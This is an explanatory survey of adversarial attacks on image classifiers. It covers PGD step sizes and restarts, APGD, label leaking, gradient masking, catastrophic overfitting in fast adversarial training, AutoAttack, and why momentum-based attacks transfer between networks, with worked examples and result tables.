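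In this example, a single random start is therefore worse than starting from the clean image, which leads to the higher peak. Using several random starts helps, because five independent starts would all end at the lower peak only about 0.5% of the time. A test with restarts runs the whole attack from each starting point and counts the image as broken if any run breaks it. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) uses this test with three restarts on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images.

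On real networks, the peaks seem to be more alike in height. Mądry's group started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended at many different points, about as far apart as random points in the box, but their final losses were similar, with no outliers. The group conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much better maxima than PGD, and called PGD "universal" among such attacks.

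Restarts still made a difference in their own tests. They trained an MNIST network on PGD images at ε = 0.3 (on the 0–1 scale), then attacked it with steps of 0.01:

| Attack | Gradients per image | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 40 | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 100 | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 starts | 800 | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 2,000 | 89.3% |

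Starting the attack from twenty points instead of one lowered accuracy by 2.5 to 2.8 percentage points, so for a few images in a hundred, the attack's success depended on where it started.

The conjecture has held up fairly well for the networks that prompted it. Three years later, Croce and Hein's AutoAttack reduced the MNIST network's accuracy to 88.5% and the CIFAR-10 network's to 44.0%, where Mądry and colleagues had measured 45.8%. The conjecture fails for defences whose gradients mislead the attack.

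### Choosing the step size and the number of steps

Kurakin's group used a step size of α = 1, so every intermediate image was a valid 8-bit image. They took min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) steps, or 5 at ε = 4, 10 at ε = 8 and 20 at ε = 16. They chose this number by rule of thumb, to let pixel values reach the edge of the budget without too much computation. At ε = 16 there are four spare steps, so a value can take two steps in the wrong direction and still reach the edge.

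Dong's rule sets the step size to α = ε/T, so a pixel value changes by the full ε only if all T of its steps go in the same direction. With ε = 16 and T = 10, each step is 1.6.

A convenient way to compare such settings is αT/ε, the total distance a pixel value can travel divided by the budget. If this ratio is below 1, the attack can't use its whole budget. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) describes a case with tabular cybersecurity data in which PGD had come out weaker than FGSM. PGD was taking ten steps of 0.01, so it could use at most a third of its 0.30 budget. It overtook FGSM once α was 0.05 or more. The paper calls the problem specific to normalised tabular data, but the arithmetic is the same for images.

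When αT/ε is 2, the attack can get from any point in the box to any other, which matters when it starts from a random point. If the gradient never changes and α = ε/T, an attack that starts from the clean image moves every pixel value to the correct edge of the box. With a uniformly random start, half the pixel values begin on the wrong side of their clean value and stop short of that edge by ε/2 on average. Adding a random start to Dong's settings without increasing α therefore weakens the attack in this simple case.

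Papers from 2025 and 2026 follow two main conventions. Transfer attacks on ImageNet-style photographs stay close to Dong's settings. Wang and colleagues, who describe these settings as common practice, keep the same α for targeted attacks but take 300 steps. *The Scissors Effect* (2026), another transfer-attack paper, uses a slightly larger α. White-box tests tend to have longer paths, as in *GraphRectify*, Durgule's study and the defence paper *DRIFT* (2025). *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) sets α = 2.5ε/T, so the path length is always 2.5ε. This suits its experiments, which test each network at dozens of budgets.

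| Source | ε (0–255 scale) | α | T | αT/ε |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kurakin and colleagues, 2016 | 16 | 1 | 20 | 1.25 |
| Dong and colleagues, 2017 | 16 | 1.6 | 10 | 1 |
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017, CIFAR-10 | 8 | 2 | 7 or 20 | 1.75 or 5 |
| *DRIFT*, 2025 | 4 | 0.4 | 40 | 4 |
| Doldo and colleagues, 2025 | 4 or 8 | ε/4 | up to 1,000 | up to 250 |
| Wang and colleagues, 2026, untargeted | 16 | 1.6 | 10 | 1 |
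| *The Scissors Effect*, 2026, ImageNet | 16 | 2 | 10 | 1.25 |
| *GraphRectify*, 2026 | 8 | 2 | 10 or 20 | 2.5 or 5 |
| Durgule, 2026 | 25.5 or 51 | ε/4 | 20 | 5 |

The number of steps matters less than these differences suggest, because most successful attacks succeed within the first few steps. Doldo's group tested 12 defended networks and found that successful attacks took a median of two or three steps of ε/4. The rest of the computation goes into images that the network still classifies correctly. Some of these are misclassified after more steps, and the accuracy of Mądry's CIFAR-10 network fell from 50.0% after 7 steps to 45.8% after 20. In Durgule's tests, the loss levelled off before the twentieth step, and the loss curves were similar for networks with substantially different robust accuracy. A flat curve therefore shows only that the attack has stopped making progress.

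Checking the predicted label after every step lets the attack stop at its first success. This saves most of the computation on easy images and prevents later steps from undoing the success. According to Doldo and colleagues, the standard PGD code in three popular libraries always ran all T steps without checking.

The attack can also stop early on a resistant image if the perturbation starts to repeat. With a fixed step size, no momentum and a deterministic network, the next step depends only on the current image. If the perturbation returns to an earlier value, as it did in the two-value example with α = 1, it will repeat the same cycle forever, so stopping there doesn't change the result. Doldo's group saw such cycles often, always on the boundary of the box. On one large ImageNet network, stopping at the first repeat cut the total from 29.1 million iterations to 2.7 million, and the measured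 robust accuracy stayed at 58.15%. On two CIFAR-100 networks, few runs entered a cycle within 1,000 steps, and stopping early saved less than 2% of the iterations.

### APGD and automatic step sizes

A large fixed step can jump back and forth over a peak in the loss, while a small one may not reach it. Croce and Hein tried fixed steps from ε/100 to 2ε, with momentum, for 1,000 iterations on four defended networks. The loss tended to level off below the best value they could find, whichever step size they used. Their alternative, Auto-PGD (APGD), starts with large steps and shortens them when progress stalls. The user chooses only the number of iterations.

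The first step size is 2ε, enough to cross the whole box. APGD then reviews its progress at fixed checkpoints, which come closer together towards the end. In a run of 100 iterations they fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each one, APGD halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

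After halving the step size, the attack continues from the image with the highest loss so far. With ε = 8, the step size starts at 16 levels and would reach 1 after step 70 if every checkpoint halved it. The attack outputs the image with the highest loss, which may not be the last one.

APGD also includes momentum. It first computes the point z that an ordinary clipped sign step would reach, and then moves to:

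xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + 0.75(z − xₜ) + 0.25(xₜ − xₜ₋₁))

In the two-value example, a plain attack with a fixed step of 2ε jumps to (1, 1) and then alternates between that corner and (−1, −1). APGD also moves to (1, 1) first, but its shortened moves then take it to (−0.25, −0.25) and (0.375, 0.375). At the latter point the two gradient entries have opposite signs, and two more steps take it through (1, −0.5) to the maximum at (1, −1). It arrives before the first checkpoint of a 100-iteration run, so momentum is enough here without halving the step size.

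Croce and Hein compared APGD with six fixed-step versions of PGD, with and without momentum, on 43 defended networks. Using the cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks, but the average gain was small. The fixed-step version that most often did best, with momentum and α = ε/4, left an average robust accuracy of 54.84%, compared with 54.00% for APGD. APGD lost mostly on networks with misleading gradients, where a constant step of 2ε worked best.

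Doldo's group disputes APGD's advantage over plain PGD. In their tests on seven CIFAR networks, plain PGD with α = ε/4 gave lower robust accuracy than APGD on five, by more than ten points on three of them. But Croce and Hein had also tested one of the seven at the same budget, and a single 100-iteration run of APGD reduced its accuracy to 61.74%. Doldo's group reports 69.35% for APGD with five such runs, which should have made the attack stronger, and 62.02% for plain PGD. Their APGD runs were probably set up incorrectly, at least for this network. Croce and Hein's APGD result is within 0.3 points of the plain PGD result from Doldo's group.

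## Checking whether a failed attack means a robust model

When an attack fails on most images, either the classifier is robust or the attack was too weak. Kurakin and colleagues got both impressions from one kind of network. They trained Inception v3 on ImageNet, replacing half of each batch with images from the one-step least-likely-class attack at random sizes up to ε = 16. Then they attacked it with one step and with many:

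| Accuracy under the least-likely-class attack | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained network, one step | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| Trained network, iterated | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| Ordinary network, iterated | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

A tester who ran only the one-step attack would conclude that ε = 16 lowered the network's accuracy by less than four points from 77.6% on clean images. The iterated attack lowered it to 1.5% at the same ε, less than a point above the accuracy of a network without this training. The trained network did slightly worse than the ordinary one against the untargeted iterated attack, with 23.2% accuracy compared with 25.9%.

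### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues trained another copy of the model on FGSM images, which the attacker computes from the correct label. At ε = 16, this copy classified 87.0% of the attacked images correctly, but only 76.6% of the clean ones. It must therefore have misclassified at least 10.4% of the test images before the attack and classified them correctly after it.

This probably happens because a single step turns the label in the loss into a simple, predictable sign pattern, and a network trained on such patterns can learn to infer the label from them. A copy trained and tested on the least-likely-class attack, which never uses the correct label, did not show the effect. It scored 72.0% on attacked images and 77.3% on clean ones. The effect also disappeared with iterated attacks, presumably because their perturbations vary more.

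Label leaking can go unnoticed when the attack still raises the overall error rate. This happened with Goodfellow's 2014 MNIST network, which leaked 79 labels in 10,000 test images at ε = 0.3 (on the 0–1 scale).

Kurakin and colleagues advise against testing with FGSM on the correct label, and suggest using the network's predicted label instead. But this doesn't change the perturbation on images the network classifies correctly, because the predicted label is the correct one. A tester who counts successes only on those images should use the least-likely class or an iterated attack.

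### Gradient masking

Label leaking can't explain the 73.9%, since that attack didn't use the correct label. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) examined the same Inception v3 model and found gradient masking, meaning that the model's gradients no longer led a one-step attack to the harmful perturbations nearby.

One-step training with FGSM looks for the weights that minimise the average of:

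J(x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y)), y)

The weights determine both how the network classifies the attacked image and which way the attack moves, so training can lower the loss on attacked images in two ways. It can make the loss low throughout the box around each clean image, which is real robustness. It can also curve the loss surface near the clean image so that the gradient there points in a harmless direction, while the loss stays high elsewhere in the box. Tramèr and colleagues call the second outcome a degenerate minimum.

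One pixel value is enough to show the trick. Let δ be its change, scaled so that the budget runs from −1 to 1, and let the loss be:

J = 0.1 + 0.1δ + 2δ² − 2.1δ³

The gradient at δ = 0 is 0.1, so FGSM moves to δ = 1, where the loss is 0.1, the same as at the start. At δ = −1 the loss is 4.1, which guarantees an error in a ten-class problem. I-FGSM with steps of 0.25 also moves in the positive direction and ends up alternating between δ = 0.5 and δ = 0.75. But if the attack first moves at random to δ = −0.5, the gradient there is −3.5 and the next step leads to the error. A random move to δ = 0.5 doesn't help, so a tester needs to try several random starts.

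Tramèr's group built an attack on this idea. It takes a random step and then a gradient-sign step with what remains of the budget:

x′ = x + α · sign(random normal noise)
x* = x′ + (ε − α) · sign(∇ₓJ(x′, y))

They also ran a version aimed at the least likely class, with ε = 16 and α = 8. These are the error rates:

| Network | Clean | One step | Random step, then one step | Two gradient steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
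| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
| Inception v3, one-step training | 22.0% | 26.6% | 64.8% | 58.3% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 56.3% | 69.9% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, one-step training | 19.8% | 21.4% | 37.5% | 41.6% |

On the trained Inception v3, using half the perturbation budget for random noise raised the error rate by 38 points. This also worked better than taking two gradient steps, so for this network the gradient at the clean image was less useful than a random direction.

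The trained network's gradient hadn't vanished. Its average length was 0.17, against 0.10 in the ordinary network, but it was a worse predictor of the loss farther from the input. The one-step attack reached about 7% of the loss that an iterated attack found on the trained network, compared with about 19% on the ordinary one.

Images crafted on other networks also fooled the trained Inception v3 more often than images crafted on the network itself, 35% to 36% of the time compared with 26.6%. Images crafted on the trained network fooled Inception v4 31.1% of the time, compared with 39.2% for images crafted on the ordinary Inception v3. If training had only made the network resist strong perturbations, perturbations crafted on it should still have worked well on other networks. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that training had weakened the attack.

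### Training on other networks' images

Ensemble adversarial training makes it less useful for a network to distort its own gradients. In each batch, the adversarial images come from either the network being trained or one of a few other networks with fixed weights. The network being trained can't weaken perturbations computed on the other networks.

| Inception v3 trained on | Clean error | One-step white-box error | Worst black-box error |
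| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean images only | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Its own one-step images | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Its own and two other networks' | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Its own and three other networks' | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |

The last column gives the highest error rate among 20 attacks transferred from networks not used in training. Adding a third fixed network hardly changed this rate, so most of the benefit seems to come from generating attacks on a network other than the one being trained, and little from using a variety of networks.

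Ensemble adversarial training also reduced the gradient masking. Two gradient steps again caused more errors than a random step followed by one gradient step. But having useful gradients did not make these networks robust. White-box attacks with several steps, or with a random first step, still fooled them about as often as they fooled the network trained only on its own adversarial images. Ensemble adversarial training defends against transferred attacks, so when a transfer paper reports success on a network with "ens" in its name, the result is little evidence of how that network would do in a white-box test.

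### Catastrophic overfitting

For some years researchers took these results to mean that one-step training could not produce white-box robustness. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, showed that it can, if each attack starts from a random point in the box. They trained CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 8 and tested them with 50 steps of PGD and ten restarts:

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
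| --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM from the clean image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| FGSM from a random point, α = 8 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| FGSM from a random point, α = 10 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM from a random point, α = 16 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% |

The one-step runs took about 12 minutes each and the PGD run took 69. In both runs that ended at zero, the training attack moved every pixel value to the edge of its budget. A full step from the clean image does this, and so does a step of 2ε from anywhere in the box (apart from values that hit the end of the pixel range). The network is never trained on the perturbations in between. Wong and colleagues suggest that Tramèr's random step fails as a training method for the same reason. If both steps have size ε/2, each value changes by either 0 or the full ε. An MNIST network that Tramèr's group trained on such images classified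 over 90% of them correctly, but only 18.0% of images from 20-step PGD.

In the failed runs, accuracy under PGD rose normally for a while and then suddenly dropped to zero, even on the training images. Wong's group named this catastrophic overfitting. When they checked PGD accuracy on a small batch during training and stopped at the drop, the first failed run reached 38.86% and the second 40.38%.

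Random starts make the collapse less likely but do not rule it out. *SORA* (2026) lists several types of later remedies, including larger noise and step sizes that adapt during training. Pan (2026) studied the collapse itself in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, retraining a CIFAR-10 network with plain FGSM and saving its weights every 100 batches. Between two consecutive checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%.

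At each checkpoint Pan also kept a running average of the weights, and the averaged model's accuracy under PGD stayed at 44% to 46% throughout. Along a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones, the training loss changed by at most 7.5%, but robustness fell by 69% to 77%. Training therefore does almost nothing to bring the weights back. This fits Tramèr's argument that the objective doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of minimum, and also shows that no loss barrier separates them.

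During the collapse, accuracy under a three-step PGD attack with α = 2 rose to 86%. Three steps of 2 can move a pixel at most 6 of the 8 allowed levels from its starting point, so a short iterated attack can fail to reveal the collapse, as FGSM does.

Two other explanations concern what the network learns. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) argues that the network learns to treat the perturbation as a trigger, like the hidden pattern in a backdoored model. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that the network almost completely forgets features that several classes share. Neither excludes Pan's account of why training fails to recover, but the trigger explanation is harder to reconcile with Pan's view that the training attack eventually has no effect. Comparing FGSM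 accuracy with clean accuracy after the collapse would help distinguish the two. If the perturbation is harmless, the accuracies should be about equal, whereas a trigger that carries the label could raise FGSM accuracy above clean accuracy, as in label leaking.

Pan's remedy is to reset the weights to their running average whenever validation accuracy under PGD falls more than 8 points below its best. The reset works only if the average is still robust. It can't save plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifts too, so Pan combines it with a loss that keeps the network's logits on clean and attacked images close together. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8:

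| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM with random starts | 43.1% | 21.4% | 16.3% |
| N-FGSM (larger noise, no clipping) | 47.8% | 24.9% | 18.8% |
| LIET (2025, eliminates label information) | 50.0% | 26.6% | 19.9% |
| Pan's method with resets | 50.5% | 27.2% | 20.5% |
| Multi-step PGD with averaged weights | 50.5% | 26.9% | 19.8% |

One-step training has thus roughly caught up with multi-step training on these benchmarks, with about half the computation. It is less certain that resets reliably prevent collapse. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without resets, and none of four did with them, but Pan notes that this is still compatible with a true collapse rate of up to 53%. The timing of the reset also matters. On one run, a threshold of 8 points gave 50.6%, while a threshold of 10 took effect an epoch later and gave 7.9%. Another run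 collapsed on the test images while its validation score stayed high. Anyone who uses one-step training therefore still has to test the finished network with a strong attack.

### Warning signs

A defence's design can also cause misleading gradients. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on such gradients. Some used operations without a useful derivative, some added randomness, and some ran computations so deep that gradients vanished or exploded. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. The paper also listed five signs of misleading gradients, and Carlini and colleagues expanded the list a year later. Most of these signs depend on the principle that an attacker with more options can't do worse, provided the attack uses those options well.

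An iterative attack could always reproduce the single step, so if it does worse than a single-step attack, its later steps got stuck or followed bad gradients. Before attributing the result to the network, it is worth checking that the step size times the number of steps, αT, is at least ε.

If a black-box attack beats a white-box one, the white-box attack was weaker than it could have been, because a white-box attacker can run any black-box attack too. Transferred images and attacks that use only the model's outputs both avoid the target's gradients, so they often succeed where masking has stopped a gradient attack. Carlini's group recommends transferring from a source model as similar to the target as possible, such as the same network without the defence, and comparing results image by image, since a good average can hide images that only the black-box attack breaks.

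**Random sampling finds errors that the gradient attack missed.** This should almost never happen, because random perturbations rarely point in a direction that causes an error. A reasonable check tests a few hundred thousand random points for each of about a hundred images.

**Attack success falls, or levels off below 100%, as ε grows.** Any image allowed at a small ε is also allowed at a larger one, so raising ε shouldn't lower the success rate, except with FGSM, which can overshoot at large ε. At ε = 128 the attacker can turn every picture into the same flat grey. The classifier must then give them all the same label, so its accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes, can't exceed 10%. Higher accuracy at that ε shows that the attack is failing.

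**If more steps or restarts change the result**, the measured accuracy hasn't settled. Hardly any real attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000, so stopping early isn't a realistic limit. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps to check that success doesn't rise, and trying at least ten random starts. At ε = 8 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, they expect white-box attacks with a step size of 1 to settle within 100 to 1,000 steps, though an attack on one defence took a million. A steady result is some evidence of robustness but not proof, because gradient masking can also stall an attack.

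Faulty attack code alone can produce several of these signs. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) reports on AttackBench, a benchmark of attack implementations, and warns against using off-the-shelf code without validating it. Running the attack on an undefended network first is a quick way to check the code.

A model can also pass all five of the original checks and still depend on masking. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) showed this with a defence that adds random noise to the network's weights. On 100 ImageNet classes at ε = 4, the noise appeared to raise a ResNet-50's accuracy under ten-step PGD from 50.9% to 60.6%. When the attacker averaged the gradient over 25 draws of the noise before each step, accuracy fell to 44.5%, lower than without the noise. Any test of a randomised classifier needs this averaging, which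 is called expectation over transformation. Carlini's group describes its own checklist as neither necessary nor sufficient.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack because even papers that tried to follow such guidelines were getting their evaluations wrong. It removes most of the tester's choices and always runs the same four attacks:

| Attack | What it does | Setting |
| --- | --- | --- |
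| APGD, cross-entropy loss | untargeted gradient attack with automatic step sizes | 100 steps, one start |
| APGD, targeted DLR loss | the same, aimed at one wrong class at a time | 100 steps for each of 9 classes |
| Targeted FAB | looks for the smallest change that crosses into the target class | 100 steps for each of 9 classes |
| Square Attack | random search using only output scores | 5,000 queries |

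The nine target classes are the wrong classes with the highest scores on the clean image. They include every wrong class on CIFAR-10, but only 9 of the 999 on ImageNet.

The DLR (difference of logits ratio) loss avoids the vanishing gradient that cross-entropy can have on very confident networks. Take the logits 2, 1 and 0 with the first class correct. Multiplying them by 200 leaves every decision unchanged, but in single-precision arithmetic it reduces the cross-entropy gradient to exact zeros. The untargeted DLR loss is:

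DLR = −(z_y − largest other logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

It equals −0.5 for these logits at either scale, and becomes positive once the network makes an error. The targeted version puts the target's logit in the numerator and also uses the fourth-largest logit in the denominator, so it needs at least four classes.

The choice of loss can determine whether an attack succeeds. One CIFAR-10 defence kept 89.5% accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy and 0.0% under APGD with the targeted DLR loss. Across the 49 models in the main comparison, APGD with the targeted DLR loss was never more than 12 percentage points behind the best of the four attacks, whereas each of the others was at least 59 points behind on some model. Square Attack, which is gradient-free, gave the lowest accuracy on all but one of the MNIST models.

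Randomised defences need a different attack configuration. For these, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients per step, used untargeted losses and dropped FAB, because its adversarial examples lie so close to the decision boundary that a little noise can restore the correct classification.

*Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) calls AutoAttack the de facto standard test, and RobustBench still uses it, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). Some papers shorten it to save computation. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB, cuts the steps from 100 to 40, and reports accuracies about 0.5% higher than RobustBench's. This difference is as large as Pan's lead over LIET on CIFAR-10, so scores from the full and shortened versions shouldn't be ranked together.

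AutoAttack's fixed design is also its main weakness. *Adversarial Frontiers* argues that testing at only one ε can make a failed attack look like robustness, and favours measuring accuracy across a range of ε values. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* notes that RobustBench lists the best known accuracy for each model beside the AutoAttack figure. This allows for other attacks doing better than AutoAttack. Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack only as a minimum test for new defences.

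The attack also has to suit the defence. Suppose a defence cleans each image before classifying it, using a step that has no useful derivative. The attacker can run that step exactly when computing the prediction, but compute the gradient as if the step had left the image unchanged. This gradient is approximate, but *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* found that over many iterations it was good enough to break defences of this kind.

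## Crafting on one model to fool another: more steps, less transfer, and momentum

In 2016 and 2017, researchers found that FGSM's images usually fooled other networks more often than I-FGSM's did, even though I-FGSM worked better in white-box tests. FGSM often failed on the network that supplied its gradient. Part of the transfer gap came from how the researchers counted successes, and part from how they set the step size.

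### Two ways of counting transfer

For *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues trained two copies of Inception v3 from different random starting weights. They crafted 1,000 adversarial images on the first copy at ε = 16, classified them with both copies and reported two measures. The transfer rate is the share of images that the second copy got wrong, among those that the first copy got right when clean and wrong after the attack. The error rate is the share of all 1,000 images that a copy got wrong.

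| Attack | Error rate, first copy | Transfer rate to second copy | Error rate, second copy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 65% | 56% | 52% |
| I-FGSM | 78% | 46% | 51% |
| Iterated least-likely-class | 100% | 13% | 32% |

FGSM leads I-FGSM by ten points on transfer rate and by one on error rate. The gaps differ because the two rates have different denominators. An ordinary Inception v3 misclassifies about 22% of clean images, so it probably misclassified roughly 220 of the 1,000 before the attack. If those images stayed misclassified, FGSM newly fooled the first copy on about 430 images, and 56% of 430 is about 240. I-FGSM newly fooled it on about 560, and 46% of 560 is just under 260. I-FGSM therefore produced slightly more images that fooled both copies. Its transfer rate is lower because it also fooled the first copy on about 130 harder images, few of which transferred.

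The transfer rate suits an attacker who first tries each image on the source model and sends only those that fool it, while the error rate suits one who alters every available image.

The choice of measure doesn't explain the whole gap. Kurakin's group also used an Inception v3 with a different activation function and an Inception v4, which gives 12 pairs of source and target. FGSM transferred better than I-FGSM in all 12 on both measures, by an average of 15.4 points on transfer rate and 4.6 on error rate. The pair in the table has the smallest gap. The least-likely-class attack transferred poorly on both measures. It fooled the first copy on almost every image, but the second copy's error rate was only about ten points higher than on clean images.

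FGSM also transfers clearly better than I-FGSM when measured by top-5 error, which counts an image as wrong only if the correct label is not among the five highest-scoring classes. The second copy's top-5 error was 28% on FGSM images and 17% on I-FGSM images. On the first copy, which was used to craft the images, the order was reversed, at 46% and 76%. I-FGSM had pushed the correct label far down the first copy's ranking, but often only a few places down the second copy's. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that iterative attacks overfit to the weights of one network, but did not test the idea further.

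### Underfitting and overfitting

Dong and colleagues took up this explanation a year later. All their networks classified all 1,000 clean images correctly, so every success rate has the same denominator. These are the results for images crafted on Inception v3 at ε = 16, with ten steps for the two iterative attacks:

| Target model | FGSM | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inception v4 | 28.2% | 22.8% | 48.8% |
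| Inception-ResNet v2 | 26.2% | 19.9% | 48.0% |
| ResNet v2-152 | 25.3% | 16.2% | 35.6% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, ensemble adversarial training | 4.8% | 4.1% | 7.8% |

They used each of the four ordinary networks in turn as the source. FGSM transferred better than I-FGSM in 10 of the 12 source-target pairs of ordinary networks. MI-FGSM, their version of I-FGSM with momentum, beat both in all 12, with 1.8 to 3 times the success rate of I-FGSM.

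In their account, FGSM underfits the source model because it applies a linear approximation over too large a distance, while I-FGSM overfits because it greedily follows the gradient into a poor local maximum. They compare crafting an image to training a model, with the source model as the training data and unseen networks as the test data. Networks trained on the same task have similar decision boundaries around an image, but each also has small irregular regions where it alone misclassifies images, so an image that ends up in such a region fools only that network.

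As the number of steps T rose from 1 to 10, I-FGSM's success on unseen networks gradually fell, while MI-FGSM's stayed high. The cosine similarity between successive perturbations, which is 1 when they point the same way, was also higher for MI-FGSM, so its direction was steadier.

The first result may also be due to step size. Dong's group set α = ε/T, so each step shrank as the number of steps grew. In *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2022) varied step size and the number of steps separately, with ResNet-50 as the source. At a fixed step size, more steps increased transfer until it levelled off, and with enough steps I-FGSM transferred better than FGSM. The same happened when they added momentum.

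This is hard to reconcile with the idea that long optimisation on one network causes the overfitting, because the extra steps should then have reduced transfer. Under Dong's rule, a pixel value that takes even one step back ends short of the edge of the budget, whereas extra steps of a fixed size can still take it there. In their 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues run I-FGSM with Dong's settings and still attribute its poor transfer to overfitting.

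More steps also push the correct label further down an unseen network's ranking, though not very far. With α = 1, its average rank after 20 steps was only about 15th of 1,000, and larger steps took it to about 40th. Zhang and colleagues blame the cross-entropy loss, which concentrates on wrong classes that already have a high probability. Their alternative subtracts the average cross-entropy over all K classes from the loss for the correct label. The logarithm terms cancel, leaving:

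RCE = (1/K) Σ zᵢ − z_y

The gradient of this loss gives every wrong class the same weight throughout the attack. The loss reportedly pushes the correct label further down on both the source model and unseen networks.

### The momentum update

MI-FGSM keeps a running sum g of past gradients and steps along its sign. It starts with g₀ = 0 and x₀ = x, and repeats:

gₜ₊₁ = μgₜ + ∇ₓJ(xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)‖₁
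xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁))

Dong and colleagues leave the clipping step out of their 2017 paper but include it on their later conference poster. The paper's formula for the targeted sum omits the gradient symbol from the numerator, which is clearly a misprint.

Suppose one pixel value's normalised gradient alternates between +3 and −1 (in arbitrary units), and the attack takes ten steps of 1.6. I-FGSM alternately raises and lowers the value, so it ends where it began. MI-FGSM with μ = 1 uses the sign of the running sum of these gradients, which goes 3, 2, 5, 4, 7 and so on. The sum is always positive, so MI-FGSM raises the value by the full 16.

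The running sum needs each gradient divided by its L1 norm, because a large gradient would otherwise outweigh the small ones. I-FGSM can skip this division because the sign already discards the gradient's overall size. Dong and colleagues observed that gradient size varied considerably between steps. The cross-entropy formula gives one reason. The gradient is tiny while the network is confident in the correct label, but the weight on the correct logit approaches 1 once the attack succeeds, so without normalisation the first few gradients would contribute little to the sum.

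"Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum" notes that other norms would also work for normalizing the gradient. Dividing by the mean absolute value gives the same image as dividing by the L1 norm, because the two differ by a constant factor. Implementations should handle a zero gradient to avoid dividing by zero.

The decay factor μ controls how much past gradients count. At μ = 0, the attack is I-FGSM. Dong's group crafted examples on Inception v3 with values from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1, and success on unseen networks peaked around μ = 1, where every past gradient has equal weight. Above 1, older gradients count for more than newer ones. At μ = 2, the first gradient has more weight than all later ones together, so the attack stays close to FGSM. Most later papers use μ = 1.

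### A better direction or a larger perturbation?

Dong and colleagues also mentioned a simpler explanation, that steadier steps increase the perturbation's L2 norm, which may itself help transfer. In the alternating example, I-FGSM leaves the pixel value unchanged and MI-FGSM moves it by 16, though both stay within the same L∞ budget. Kurakin's results also suggest that larger perturbations transfer better. When ε doubled from 8 to 16, the number of images that fooled the source model rose by less than 1%, but the number that also fooled the other copy rose by more than 20%.

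Chen, Tao and colleagues (2021) tested this explanation in *Measuring the Transferability of ℓ∞ Attacks by the ℓ2 Norm*. They measured each perturbation's root mean square error (RMSE), which is its L2 norm divided by √n, where n is the number of pixel values. At ε = 16, the RMSE was around 7 for PGD, around 12 for PGD with momentum, and close to the maximum of 16 for FGSM. Ten steps of 1.6 in random directions would give about 5, so many of PGD's steps must cancel out.

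Chen and colleagues then compared seven optimisers on four source models and nine target models, stopping each attack at the same source-model loss. Optimisers that produced larger perturbations generally transferred better. Momentum had one of the two smallest RMSEs and one of the two lowest transfer rates, and plain gradient steps scored higher on both. Adding a term that rewarded a larger L2 norm raised transfer in every case. When they stopped every attack at an RMSE of 15 instead of at the same loss, almost all the optimisers transferred equally well.

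The last test is weaker than it looks, because an RMSE of 15 under a limit of 16 means that most pixels change by the full amount allowed or close to it. The optimisers can then differ in little except the signs they choose. A test at 7 or 12 would be more informative about ordinary attacks. The second test is more convincing because it changed the size of the perturbation while holding the source model's loss fixed.

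Perturbation size can't be the whole explanation, however, because FGSM makes larger perturbations than MI-FGSM but transfers much less well. Zhang and colleagues similarly note that I-FGSM could never overtake FGSM if only the L2 norm mattered. In Dong's tests with an L2 budget, a single normalised gradient step that used the whole budget fooled Inception v4 on 41.0% of images crafted on Inception v3. Ten steps with momentum under the same limit fooled it on 67.6%.

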